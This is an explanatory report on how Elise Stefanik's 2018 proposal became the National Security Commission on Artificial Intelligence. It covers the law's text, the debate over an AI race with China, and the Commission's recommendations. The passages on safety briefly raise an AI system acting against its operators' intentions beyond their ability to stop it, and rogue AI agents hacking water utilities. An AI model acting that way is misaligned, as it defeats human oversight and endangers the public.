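# Elise Stefanik and the creation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

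## Who is Elise Stefanik, and how did her proposal for an AI commission become law?

Elise Stefanik is a Republican member of the United States House of Representatives, where she has represented New York's 21st district since January 2015. In March 2018 she introduced a bill to create an independent commission on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The bill died in committee, but Congress put a revised version into the annual defence bill, which became law in August 2018. That law created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary body that advised the President and Congress from 2019 until October 2021.

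After graduating from Harvard in 2006, Stefanik joined George W. Bush's White House, first on the Domestic Policy Council staff and then in the office of chief of staff Joshua Bolten. She later worked at two Washington foreign-policy organisations, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Foreign Policy Initiative. She was elected to the House in November 2014, at age 30, and joined the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the defence bill. By 2018 she chaired its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which oversaw the Pentagon's work on new technology, including AI.

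Her career since then has had little to do with AI. House Republicans elected her chair of their conference in May 2021, and she held the post until January 2025. President Trump nominated her that month as ambassador to the United Nations, then withdrew the nomination in March because Republicans had a narrow House majority and needed her vote. In November 2025 she announced that she would run for governor of New York instead of seeking re-election to the House in 2026. She ended her campaign in December but still planned to leave Congress. As of December 2026 she is in the last weeks of her term and sits on the Armed Services, Education and Workforce, and Intelligence committees.

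### What a commission can do, and why sponsors use the defence bill

A congressional commission is a temporary panel that Congress creates by law to study a question and report back. It can hire staff, consult experts and publish recommendations, but it cannot give orders to an agency, change a law or fund a programme. Its advice has no effect until Congress legislates or an official acts on it. Stefanik proposed a commission of this kind. It would sit in the executive branch but outside any department, and its members would count as federal employees without the usual supervision. The bill set aside no money for AI research, according to Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?* The commission would only look for ways to get agencies, universities and companies to invest more.

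The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defence policy. It authorises spending on programmes and sets their rules, while separate appropriation laws supply the money. Sponsors attach their bills to the NDAA mostly because it passes. Most bills never reach a vote, but Congress has enacted an NDAA every year for decades, and Thomas (2018), in *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, ranks it among Congress's most important annual tasks. A member who dislikes one small provision is unlikely to vote against the whole bill because of it.

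In exchange, the sponsor gives up some control. The House and Senate each pass their own version of the bill, and a conference committee typically settles the differences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*. A provision must therefore be acceptable to the committee leaders who manage the bill in the first chamber, and then survive negotiations with the other.

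Stefanik intended from the start to add her bill to the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) reported this plan the day after she introduced the bill.

### The path through Congress in 2018

On 20 March 2018 Stefanik introduced the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (H.R. 5356) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2018) lists five Republican cosponsors (Bradley Byrne, Brian Fitzpatrick, Jody Hice, Duncan Hunter and Austin Scott) and three Democratic ones (André Carson, Jim Langevin and Seth Moulton). Langevin, of Rhode Island, mattered most because he was the Subcommittee's ranking member, its senior Democrat.

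The bill went to the five House committees with jurisdiction over parts of it: Armed Services, Education and the Workforce, Foreign Affairs, Science, and Energy and Commerce. After that, ProPublica's log of the bill's progress (2018) lists only referrals to subcommittees, the last on 22 May. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

By then the Senate had a companion bill, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (S. 2806), which Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, had introduced on 9 May. Ernst chaired the Senate's armed services subcommittee on emerging threats, which made her Stefanik's counterpart. Cortez Masto sat on the Commerce Committee, which received the bill. In her office's announcement, *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (2018), Cortez Masto said she wanted the commission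 to help the country stay ahead of China and to build "guardrails" for the government's own use of AI. The Senate never passed S. 2806 either.

Stefanik's proposal passed as a floor amendment. The defence bill that reached the House floor in May already required the Defense Department to review advances in AI, but it did not create an independent commission. Stefanik proposed one in amendment 147. *Final Passage* (2018), the House Armed Services Committee's floor tracker, marks the amendment as both late and revised. Mac Thornberry of Texas, who chaired the full committee, bundled it with 22 other amendments for a single vote, including ones on the military rank of Congress's physician and security cooperation with Eritrea.

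The House approved the bundle by voice vote on 24 May. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) shows that only Thornberry, Speaker Paul Ryan and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke on it, and none mentioned AI. Thornberry thanked the staff who had reviewed 578 proposed amendments, and Ryan talked about military readiness and pay. Such bundles generally hold amendments that the managers on both sides have agreed to accept, so the vote is decent evidence that the committee's leaders had no objection, but almost no evidence of what other members thought about a commission on AI. The House passed the whole defence bill the same day, by 351 votes to 66.

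The Senate passed its own version on 18 June. The House passed the conference committee's text on 26 July by 359 to 54, and the Senate passed it on 1 August by 87 to 10. Trump signed it on 13 August at Fort Drum, an Army post in Stefanik's district. Section 1051 of the act established the commission.

### What changed between the bill and the law

Much of H.R. 5356 came through intact. Both Senate bill and final law kept its reporting schedule, its closing date of 1 October 2020, its limit of $10 million and its definition of AI. The main differences were these:

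| | H.R. 5356 (March) | S. 2806 (May) | Section 1051 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Named by the executive branch | 3, by the Secretary of Defense | 2 by the Secretary of Defense, 1 by the Secretary of Commerce | As in S. 2806 |
| Named by members of Congress | 8, by the leaders of two committees | 12, by the leaders of six committees | As in S. 2806 |
| Reports must be public | No such rule | Yes, with a classified annex if needed | As in S. 2806 |
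| Room for dissenting opinions | No such rule | Yes | No such rule |
| Economic security among the subjects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data privacy among the subjects | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the law, Congress chose twelve of the Commission's fifteen members, the Secretary of Defense two, and the Secretary of Commerce one. HSToday gives the same split for the panel that served. Congress's seats belonged to the chair and the senior minority member of each of six committees: Armed Services and Intelligence in both chambers, Commerce in the Senate, and Energy and Commerce in the House. Democrats, then the minority in both chambers, therefore controlled half of Congress's picks. An appointer who missed the deadline lost the seat, and the panel would shrink accordingly. Summaries of the law often misstate who made the appointments. C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning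 in 2019* (2018) gave Congress's share to the defence committees alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm summary, *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), mentioned the administration and the committee chairs but left out the minority party.

The law tied the Commission less closely to the defence world than H.R. 5356 would have. The Secretary of Defense and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees would have named all 11 members under the bill, but they named six of 15 under the law.

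Congress narrowed the subjects the Commission was to study. H.R. 5356 covered national security "including economic risk", and listed quantum computing, high-performance computing and measures to protect the privacy and security of data. Section 1051 contains none of these. Congress also limited the study of foreign investment, basic research and data-sharing to how they related to national security and defence. It replaced data privacy with a vaguer instruction to consider how AI was evolving and what mechanism might manage it. S. 2806 had the broadest list, which included displaced workers, intellectual property theft and police use of AI, but Section 1051 omits those subjects too.

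Two subjects that critics of military AI care about stayed in the proposal. The Commission had to consider the risks of American and foreign military AI, including those related to the law of armed conflict, humanitarian law and "escalation dynamics" (how a clash can grow into a larger war). This requirement barely changed between March and August. The Commission also had to consider ethics, but over the same period the scope narrowed from AI's future applications in general to those related to national security and defence.

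All this narrowing happened before the conference committee met. The ten subjects in the enacted law, which the Commission reprinted in the Federal Register's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), match Stefanik's floor amendment word for word. Nobody explained the narrowing on the House floor. A plausible guess is that it eased the bill past other committees with a claim on the subject. The leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee got two seats, while those of the Science, Education and Foreign Affairs committees got none. A remit confined to defence would have given those three committees less to object to.

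The definition of AI did not narrow the commission's task, because it probably covers nearly every system commonly called AI. It has five alternative parts, and a system that meets any one of them qualifies. One part covers software that learns from data and improves, another covers systems built to "think or act like a human", and a third covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task".

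The commission had a tight timetable. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) listed the dates that followed from the law: a first report by February 2019, annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020, and an end to the commission in October 2020. The first report was due only six months after the signing, and the appointers had up to three of those months to choose the members.

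The act provided "not more than" $10 million for the Commission, out of sums authorised for the Defense Department. This set a ceiling but did not guarantee any amount, although Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, described the act as earmarking $10 million. In December 2018 Langevin was still waiting to hear how the Pentagon planned to find funds and resources for the Commission.

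Congress later gave the Commission more time by amending Section 1051 through Section 1735 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, enacted in December 2019. By May 2020 the Commission was working to a March 2021 deadline for its final report, five months after it was originally due to close. It then stayed open until October 2021. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, it planned to spend that time helping the White House, Congress and the Pentagon carry out its advice.

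### How far the Commission was Stefanik's own work

At the Subcommittee's hearing on 11 December 2018, Langevin said that Congress had authorised the Commission "through Chairwoman Stefanik's leadership" and that he was proud to join her (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019). Members of Congress often praise one another at hearings, even across party lines, but the documents support Langevin's account. Stefanik introduced her bill seven weeks before the senators introduced theirs, announced the NDAA route at the outset, and sponsored the amendment that became Section 1051. Thomas also calls her "the key lawmaker" behind the provision.

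Stefanik did not design all of the Commission, though. H.R. 5356 does not include the 15 seats, the list of people who would fill them, the rule that reports be public, or the instruction about managing AI's evolution. These appear in Ernst and Cortez Masto's bill, S. 2806, on 9 May, and then in Stefanik's amendment 15 days later. We cannot tell from the texts who thought of them first, since offices working on companion bills often share drafts, and S. 2806 itself repeats long stretches of H.R. 5356. Still, the senators have a good claim to some credit for the Commission's design, and accounts of its origins tend to leave them out. A 2021 statement from Langevin, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, says that "Stefanik and Langevin created the NSCAI".

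Thornberry's procedural role was probably indispensable. As chairman, he managed the defence bill on the floor, and a late amendment would have been unlikely to succeed without his consent. He also seems to have cared about the subject. He attended the December hearing, where Stefanik remarked on his "deep interest" in it.

The Commission was Stefanik's initiative, and she did more than anyone else to get it into law, though its design drew partly on the Senate bill. Her formal role ended once it was enacted. The law let the leaders of full committees appoint commissioners, but Stefanik chaired only a subcommittee, so she appointed none.

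## Why did Stefanik want the commission, and does the argument from competition with China hold up?

Stefanik made her case at a hearing on 9 January 2018, in a newspaper article on 28 January, and in a statement about her bill in March. She argued that the United States needed a national AI strategy because China had a plan to lead the world in AI and was spending heavily on new technology. Her main premise was sound, although some of the figures people cited were poor measures of who was ahead. Critics of the competition framing (the view that Washington should judge AI policy mainly by whether America stays ahead of its rivals) mostly accept that China is a serious competitor. They object that treating AI as a race makes it more dangerous.

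### Her argument, step by step

The Subcommittee devoted its first hearing of 2018 to China. In her opening statement, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), Stefanik began by saying that China was raising its research spending "at an alarming pace" and closing many of its technology gaps. She said it was also favouring domestic firms and keeping foreign ones out, which would end its dependence on foreign technology and bring it millions of good jobs. She saw a security danger if China cornered the market in technologies that matter to defence.

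She then cited China's published plans, especially its goal of dominating AI by 2030. She thought these plans gave Chinese companies, universities and civil society a common road map and, with enough money and patience, might let China "leap ahead". AI systems learn from data, and Stefanik said China was on course to hold about 30% of the world's data by 2030.

Stefanik also said that China's leaders understood that new technology drives economic growth, and that Congress perhaps needed to relearn this. She was thinking of its fights over sequestration (automatic spending cuts) and continuing resolutions (stopgap budgets). She concluded that Chinese dominance was not inevitable, but that the United States had to define a national science and technology strategy. In January she wanted the Pentagon's new under secretary for research and engineering to lead the national discussion, and she had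 not yet proposed a commission.

Her article for The Washington Times (2018) repeated most of this, often word for word. She opened with an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, which the heads of Apple and Google had attended, and said it troubled her that the United States was not the host. She added that China's vision for the internet rested more on control than on democracy and open markets. Then she wrote that "in the end, this is not about China", but about what the United States had to do to keep its technological edge.

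That remark describes her remedies fairly well, though it is easy to read too much into it, since an edge is always over somebody and most of the article is about China. She wanted to modernise defence laboratories, help small businesses, encourage partnerships with industry, and write national strategies for AI, genomics and advanced computing. Apart from a line about countering adversaries' use of these technologies, everything on her list would strengthen the United States without holding China back.

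In March 2018, Stefanik introduced a bill to create the commission. In a statement quoted in Federal Times's *new bill would prepare us for artificial intelligence threat* (2018), she said it was critical to national security and the wider economy that the United States become "the global leader" in developing AI. FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits* also quotes her as saying the commission would review advances, identify the country's needs and make "actionable recommendations". She did not name China in either passage.

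Federal Times reported that on 15 March, five days before Stefanik introduced the bill, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work called for a "national AI agency" and said somebody in Congress would have to take the lead. Work later became the Commission's vice chairman. Stefanik's proposal was more modest, and her argument does not really explain why she chose a commission. It shows that the country needed a strategy, but an agency, a White House office or the Pentagon might also have written one.

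### How good was the evidence?

The three witnesses at the January hearing came from Washington think tanks, and all took China seriously as a competitor in AI. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security ranked it second only to the United States. He said that since 2014 China had published more papers than the United States on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the contest "neck and neck", though he suspected that China had exaggerated some of its achievements.

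The spending comparison was weaker. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, contrasted almost $150 billion of planned Chinese funding over five years with about $1 billion from the US government. Langevin asked whether the hearing's figures compared like with like. Carter, whose testimony had supplied the American figure, conceded that they were "not strictly apples to apples". He said American companies were investing huge sums, and he thought they were investing them better. The $150 billion also looks doubtful. In December Stefanik read out a magazine article, according to which China wanted its AI industry to be worth $150 billion by 2030. The two figures probably have the same origin. If so, Khanna was treating a target for the industry's value as a government budget.

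Her point about data has a similar weakness. When she asked what China's 30% would mean, Scharre said that hundreds of millions of people using the internet and mobile banking gave Chinese developers a valuable pool to learn from. Carter pointed to the other 70%, noting that Facebook alone had more than two billion users, while China had 1.4 billion people. Stefanik also worried about genetic data because China had banned its export while, she said, hackers linked to China were breaking into American healthcare systems. That is a good reason to protect sensitive records, but it is little evidence of who will build the best AI.

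She asked all three how a democracy could compete with a country that mobilised its whole society, and what Congress should do to make a technological "moonshot" possible. None wanted to copy China. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recalled that President Eisenhower had relied on private industry and incentives instead of imitating Soviet central planning. Scharre stressed education and attracting talented immigrants. Carter wanted the government to pay for basic research that companies would not fund, and warned that freedom alone does not guarantee innovation, since the Soviet Union had innovated in space without it. An advisory commission is at least compatible with these answers, because it can propose a national effort without directing one.

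### "Are we falling behind already?"

When Stefanik questioned Pentagon officials on 11 December 2018, the NDAA that created the Commission was already law. Section 238 of that act required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategic plan for developing AI and putting it into operational use.

The Pentagon had already started reorganising. In June, two months before the NDAA became law, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had ordered the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Deasy told the hearing that the JAIC fitted well with Section 238. The office had opened about two weeks before the hearing and had nearly 30 people. Its first projects were to predict when military equipment would need maintenance and to help with disaster relief after hurricanes and wildfires.

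Stefanik said she was "deeply concerned" by headlines predicting American defeat in the race for AI dominance. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, she then read from a *Foreign Policy* article, which said there would be many AI arms races rather than a single military one. She still asked whether America was already behind and, if so, how far, which assumed a single race.

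Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, replied that America was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Stefanik interrupted to ask how anyone could measure that. Porter pointed to academic talent, where she said even the Chinese saw the United States, Britain and Canada as well ahead, to decades of steady federal funding, and to the private sector's skill at turning research into products. The list was reasonable, but it included no figures, so nobody could use it to check later whether the lead had shrunk. Porter did not seem to think the situation was desperate, because when another member asked whether $2 billion over five years was enough for the Pentagon's main AI research programme, she called it a reasonable level.

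Stefanik also asked about "the race for data". Porter said that more data would not be enough, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was looking for algorithms that needed less. Her last question was how the JAIC would absorb the hundreds of AI projects that Shanahan had said were under way across the department. Deasy answered that some were closer to business analytics than to machine learning, and that the JAIC's main benefit would be less duplication. These practical questions fit Stefanik's claim that the subject was American performance more than China.

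### What she said later

Stefanik has not always emphasized competition with China. When the commissioners testified on 17 September 2020, Langevin chaired the hearing and Stefanik was the senior Republican. Her opening statement, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), was about how far AI could change the military, and described a simulated dogfight in which an algorithm had beaten an experienced Air Force pilot. She did not mention China in that statement or when she asked the commissioners how to make more government data available for AI. The Commission's chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was blunter. He called China a "peer" and said, "We want America to win."

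Six months later, her remarks centred on China. On 12 March 2021, after the Commission had published its final report, she told a joint hearing that China would overtake the United States within a decade unless Washington fixed its organisation and investment by 2025. At the same hearing Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, read out the report's slightly weaker judgement about what China could do: on current trends, it had "the might, the talent, and ambition" to take the lead in that time. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also shows that she noticed a problem with the Commission's timetable. One of its proposals for training government technologists would take seven years to produce its first graduates, so she asked what could be done before 2025.

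The decade she spoke of runs until 2031, so it is too early to know whether her prediction was right. Members of both parties still talk about America as the leader in AI. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that there was bipartisan support for "retaining" that lead at a congressional hearing in June.

Stefanik herself mentioned AI that month, at an Intelligence Committee hearing on the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In her opening statement, which her office published, she listed AI last among evolving threats, after drones, foreign influence operations, cyberattacks and biological threats. She said AI developments had "profound national security implications" but did not explain what they were, and she spoke of "determined adversaries" without naming China.

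### Safety, loss of control and regulation

In 2020, after praising technical demonstrations, Stefanik said that rules for using military AI were "equally important." She wanted standards, ethical principles, accountability and "appropriate" human oversight, so that the public would trust the technology. Her 2018 bill had also covered ethics, the laws of war and the danger of escalation. These are real safety concerns, but mostly about how people choose to use AI.

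Loss of control is a different problem, in which an AI system may act against the intentions of the people running it and they may be unable to stop it. The House text of Stefanik's bill does not mention this, although a catch-all clause would have let the commission study anything relevant to the common defence. She also did not raise it in her statements and questions in 2018, or in her opening remarks in 2020, 2021 and June 2026.

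Her Subcommittee had certainly heard warnings about AI's dangers. At the January 2018 hearing, Langevin said it had been "a real wakeup call" to hear Elon Musk describe AI as humanity's biggest existential threat. Scharre told Khanna that the most advanced systems had many safety and control problems. In December, Porter described how researchers had made an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on it. Stefanik didn't follow up on any of these points, but members get only a few minutes for questions, so this is weak evidence about her views. By September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which all work on risks from advanced AI, had sent the Commission a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020).

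Stefanik has clearly said that the Pentagon's purchasing rules put companies off and need simplifying. She also said in 2021 that the department "must be willing to take on risk". In context, she meant the risk of giving up older weapons and adopting new systems on a limited budget, so the remark doesn't show indifference to unsafe AI. In these statements she took no position on whether the government should regulate the companies that develop AI.

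### Does race talk make AI more dangerous?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, set out the classic objection to the argument from competition in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), at about the time Stefanik was preparing her bill. They warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A government that thinks a rival is close behind will see months of testing as lost time. The rival notices the hurry, takes it as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up too. Cooperating on safety then looks like helping an enemy, even when both sides would gain from it.

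At the January 2018 hearing, Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, was worried that the White House science office had had no director for a year. Cheng replied that he might prefer a vacancy to a director who promoted high-technology cooperation with China, as an earlier director had done on space. A belief in competition makes this conclusion easier to reach but does not require it, since Scharre and Carter both disagreed with him about the vacancy.

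Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that American claims about such a race might help to start one. This is a strong objection to much of the recent rhetoric, but a weaker one to what Stefanik said in 2018, because she relied on a published Chinese plan that did aim at world leadership in AI. That plan was mainly for building an industry, though, and it is poor evidence that Beijing wanted to race to build superintelligence.

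Schmidt, the Commission's former chairman, told Congress that he wanted America to win, but he no longer treats winning as a sufficient goal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that no country could safely make an all-out bid for dominance through superintelligence, because its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks. They therefore advised against an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but they still wanted the United States to compete, for instance by making more of its own chips.

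Defenders of the framing reply that a Chinese lead would be worse than a race. At the 2021 hearing Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, pointed to China's use of AI to support genocide in Xinjiang and suppress freedom in Hong Kong. Schmidt had said in 2020 that authoritarian governments were using the technology to consolidate power. In 2026 the House Select Committee on China heard testimony that decades of stolen technology had strengthened Beijing, though other speakers cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026). On the same day Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a law to keep American AI chips out of China. He and another congressman described an "indefinite race", according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With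 China, Congressmen Say* (2026).

These are good reasons to care who leads, but they do not show that haste is the best way to keep a lead. If the race really is indefinite, a few months spent on testing are unlikely to decide it, and governments cannot safely wait for it to end before they turn to safety. A lead over China also offers little protection against an American system that its developers cannot control.

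Some politicians now want to compete and cooperate at once. In November 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for continuing talks with China on AI. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* that he argued the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. Such talks need a shared interest but not much trust, though checking that each side keeps its promises would be harder.

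Langevin had suggested a broader approach in January 2018. He wanted the United States to keep its military superiority in AI, but he asked for a strategy that would build American strength instead of one that "simply attempts to counter one country's activities". He also wanted to keep working with scientists abroad. Stefanik's statement 19 days later that "this is not about China" was similar. The main difference is that Langevin also asked how America could lead in setting international norms and making sure that other countries used AI responsibly.

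Immigration shows most clearly how the choice between these approaches affects policy. A policy designed to hurt China might shut out Chinese students. Schmidt told the 2020 hearing that shutting them out would hurt American research, because Chinese graduate students had worked on so many of the best papers written in the United States. Stefanik sided with Langevin on this question, saying in 2021 that the two of them had introduced legislation to keep technical talent in the country.

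Stefanik's case for a commission holds up better than the talk of a race with China that she sometimes used to support it. China's ambitions were a good reason to review American policy in 2018, but Langevin cosponsored the same bill without wanting a strategy aimed at China. A commission can also start from a different concern. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) asks Congress for a new one that would begin with the catastrophic risks that AI developers themselves now warn about, while still trying to preserve America's lead.

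## What did the Commission do, and what did it recommend?

The Commission began work in March 2019 and published a final report of about 750 pages in March 2021. It concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in a world changed by AI. It recommended new chip factories, much more public money for research, more technical experts in government, and armed forces that could use AI widely by 2025. It also gave detailed advice on making the government's own AI reliable, but wrote little about AI more capable than people. Critics objected to its refusal to back a ban on autonomous weapons, its early secrecy and its members' business interests.

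### The commissioners and their staff

Schmidt chaired the Commission and Work was his deputy. Four of the other members held senior jobs at companies that sell computing services to the government and other customers. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore worked on AI at Google. Two more were technology investors. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm.

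Katharina McFarland had been an assistant secretary of defence for acquisition, and Mignon Clyburn had served on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. The other five came from research and universities: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University, William Mark of the research institute SRI International, and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University. Together, the commissioners knew a great deal about building AI and about Pentagon purchasing, but none came from a civil liberties group or an arms control organisation.

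Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, led the staff. In the Commission's *Letter from the Executive Director*, he thanked government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. He also described the Commission's mission from Congress as maintaining America's advantage in AI. That is a narrow reading of Section 1051, which also covered ethics, military risks and international cooperation, but it explains much of what the Commission later proposed.

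### From briefings to a final report

The Commission started work after the February 2019 deadline for its first report and delivered an initial report that July. By November it had received more than 200 briefings, some classified, and on 4 November it sent Congress an interim report with 27 initial judgements and seven principles.

The first two principles were that leadership in AI is a national security priority and that the government should urgently adopt the technology. The next three covered shared responsibility between companies and officials, the need to train and attract talent, and ways to protect American technology without giving up free enterprise and free inquiry. The last two were that AI systems should be reliable and that their use should respect American values, including the rule of law.

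These broad principles left most of the hard choices unresolved. Two days later, Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) listed some of them: how much Western researchers should work with foreign colleagues whose governments might misuse AI, whether to exclude some foreign students, and how autonomous American weapons should be. The Commission eventually took a position on all three.

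The Commission made recommendations throughout its work. In March 2020 it recommended doubling federal spending on AI research outside defence and testing a shared national computing resource for researchers, according to its own summary in its October 2020 interim report. In July 2020 it proposed 35 more actions, including ways around the bureaucracy that slowed the Pentagon's research. In the memo with these proposals, the Commission (2020) wrote that it was drafting ethical guidelines while many of the implications "remain hypothetical", and trying to separate hype from reality.

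NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report explains that the Commission gave frequent advice because AI was changing too fast for a one-time assessment. This also suited Congress's calendar, since a proposal that arrived in spring or summer could still go into that year's NDAA. Congress had already enacted several of the Commission's proposals by the time the final report came out.

The Commission also published special papers on AI and the COVID-19 pandemic. In their joint submission, the Future of Life Institute and two other research groups praised these papers but urged the commissioners to make pandemics part of their main work. The final report did call for biosecurity to become a "top-tier priority", though the commissioners may well have reached that view on their own.

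The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They attached draft laws and executive orders so that Congress and the President could act quickly.

### What the Commission wanted to change

NSCAI's *Final Report* has two halves of eight chapters each. The first, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers the armed forces, intelligence agencies, and threats such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The second, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers research funding, skilled people, chips, and alliances.

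The commissioners feared that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they adopted AI too slowly. They blamed the Pentagon's organisation more than its technology, and wanted common digital infrastructure, staff with digital skills, and faster purchasing and budgeting in place by 2025. They also wanted the Pentagon to give up some older weapons and develop new ways of fighting. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Commission wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. The Commission gave the Pentagon a firm date for becoming "AI-ready", but left it to set the performance goals for judging whether it had succeeded.

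In its final report, the Commission recommended that the government double spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* notes that the 2026 figure would have been close to federal spending on biomedical research. Advanced AI research needed so much computing power and data that universities and small companies were struggling to keep up. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs.

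Part of the money would therefore pay for a national research infrastructure of cloud computing, test sites and shared data. Some would go to a new National Technology Foundation, which NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) describes as a sister organization to the National Science Foundation that would take bigger risks and help move ideas from the laboratory to the market.

Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. The yearly targets rise sixteenfold from 2022 to 2026 and add up to $62 billion, so the $40 billion presumably covers something narrower. Agencies probably could not have increased spending that quickly and spent the money well, especially since the Commission itself thought AI experts were scarce. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts actual government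 spending in fiscal year 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, against a target of $16 billion.

AI runs on advanced chips, and the United States no longer made the most advanced ones. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of them. A blockade or a war could cut off that supply. The Commission recommended about $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for American chip factories, and a strategy to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology.

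New factories would protect America's chip supply but would not slow China's progress, so the Commission also recommended export controls, above all on the machines that make advanced chips. Machines are easier to control than software, since anyone can copy an algorithm. The Commission wanted to coordinate the controls with allies, because China could otherwise buy from Dutch and Japanese companies, which make some of the most important machines. But it did not want a complete break with China. In a January 2021 draft, it wrote that cutting the technology ties that benefited basic research and American companies would be counterproductive.

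The Commission proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, to write a single strategy and see that departments carried it out. Different departments handle chips, research funding, visas and export controls, and none of them could weigh all four against one another. Schmidt and Work compared the council to the National Security Council, which Congress created after the Second World War. This proposal came closest to what Stefanik had asked for in January 2018.

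The Commission considered the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to an AI-ready Pentagon. It proposed a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would subsidise students' education in return for a period of government work. It also proposed a civilian reserve that would bring outside experts into government part-time, and a Digital Corps, modelled on the Army Medical Corps, for technologists already in government.

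To attract more talent from abroad, the Commission also proposed more employment-based green cards, which give foreigners permanent residence, and a green card for every AI doctoral graduate of an accredited American university. But it wanted tighter visa vetting to prevent "problematic research collaborations". These aims are compatible if officials screen individuals carefully, but slow or overly broad vetting would drive away the people the green cards were meant to keep.

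### What it said about safety

NSCAI's main safety chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, opens by treating safety as a condition for using more AI. If AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, the commissioners wrote, "operators will not use them, Congress will not fund them", and the public will not support them. The argument was probably well chosen for readers who wanted faster adoption, but it gives less guidance about a system that works well in tests, wins everyone's confidence and then does something dangerous.

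The Commission diagnosed the technical problems well. It said that AI systems often break down in unfamiliar conditions, that their limits are hard to know in advance, and that attackers can fool them. People make this worse by trusting machines too much in some situations and too little in others. Agencies' methods for testing older systems could not deal with these problems, so the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing.

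The commissioners wanted agencies to test systems continuously, monitor them in use, and design them so that one failing component would not bring down the rest. They wanted more research on how to determine why a system behaves as it does. Every department critical to national security would appoint a full-time official for responsible AI; at the time, only the Pentagon had one. Staff would have a way to report irresponsible development, and the most sensitive systems would go through a special review. These recommendations applied to AI that the government built, bought or used, and would not have required a company to test a model before releasing it to the public.

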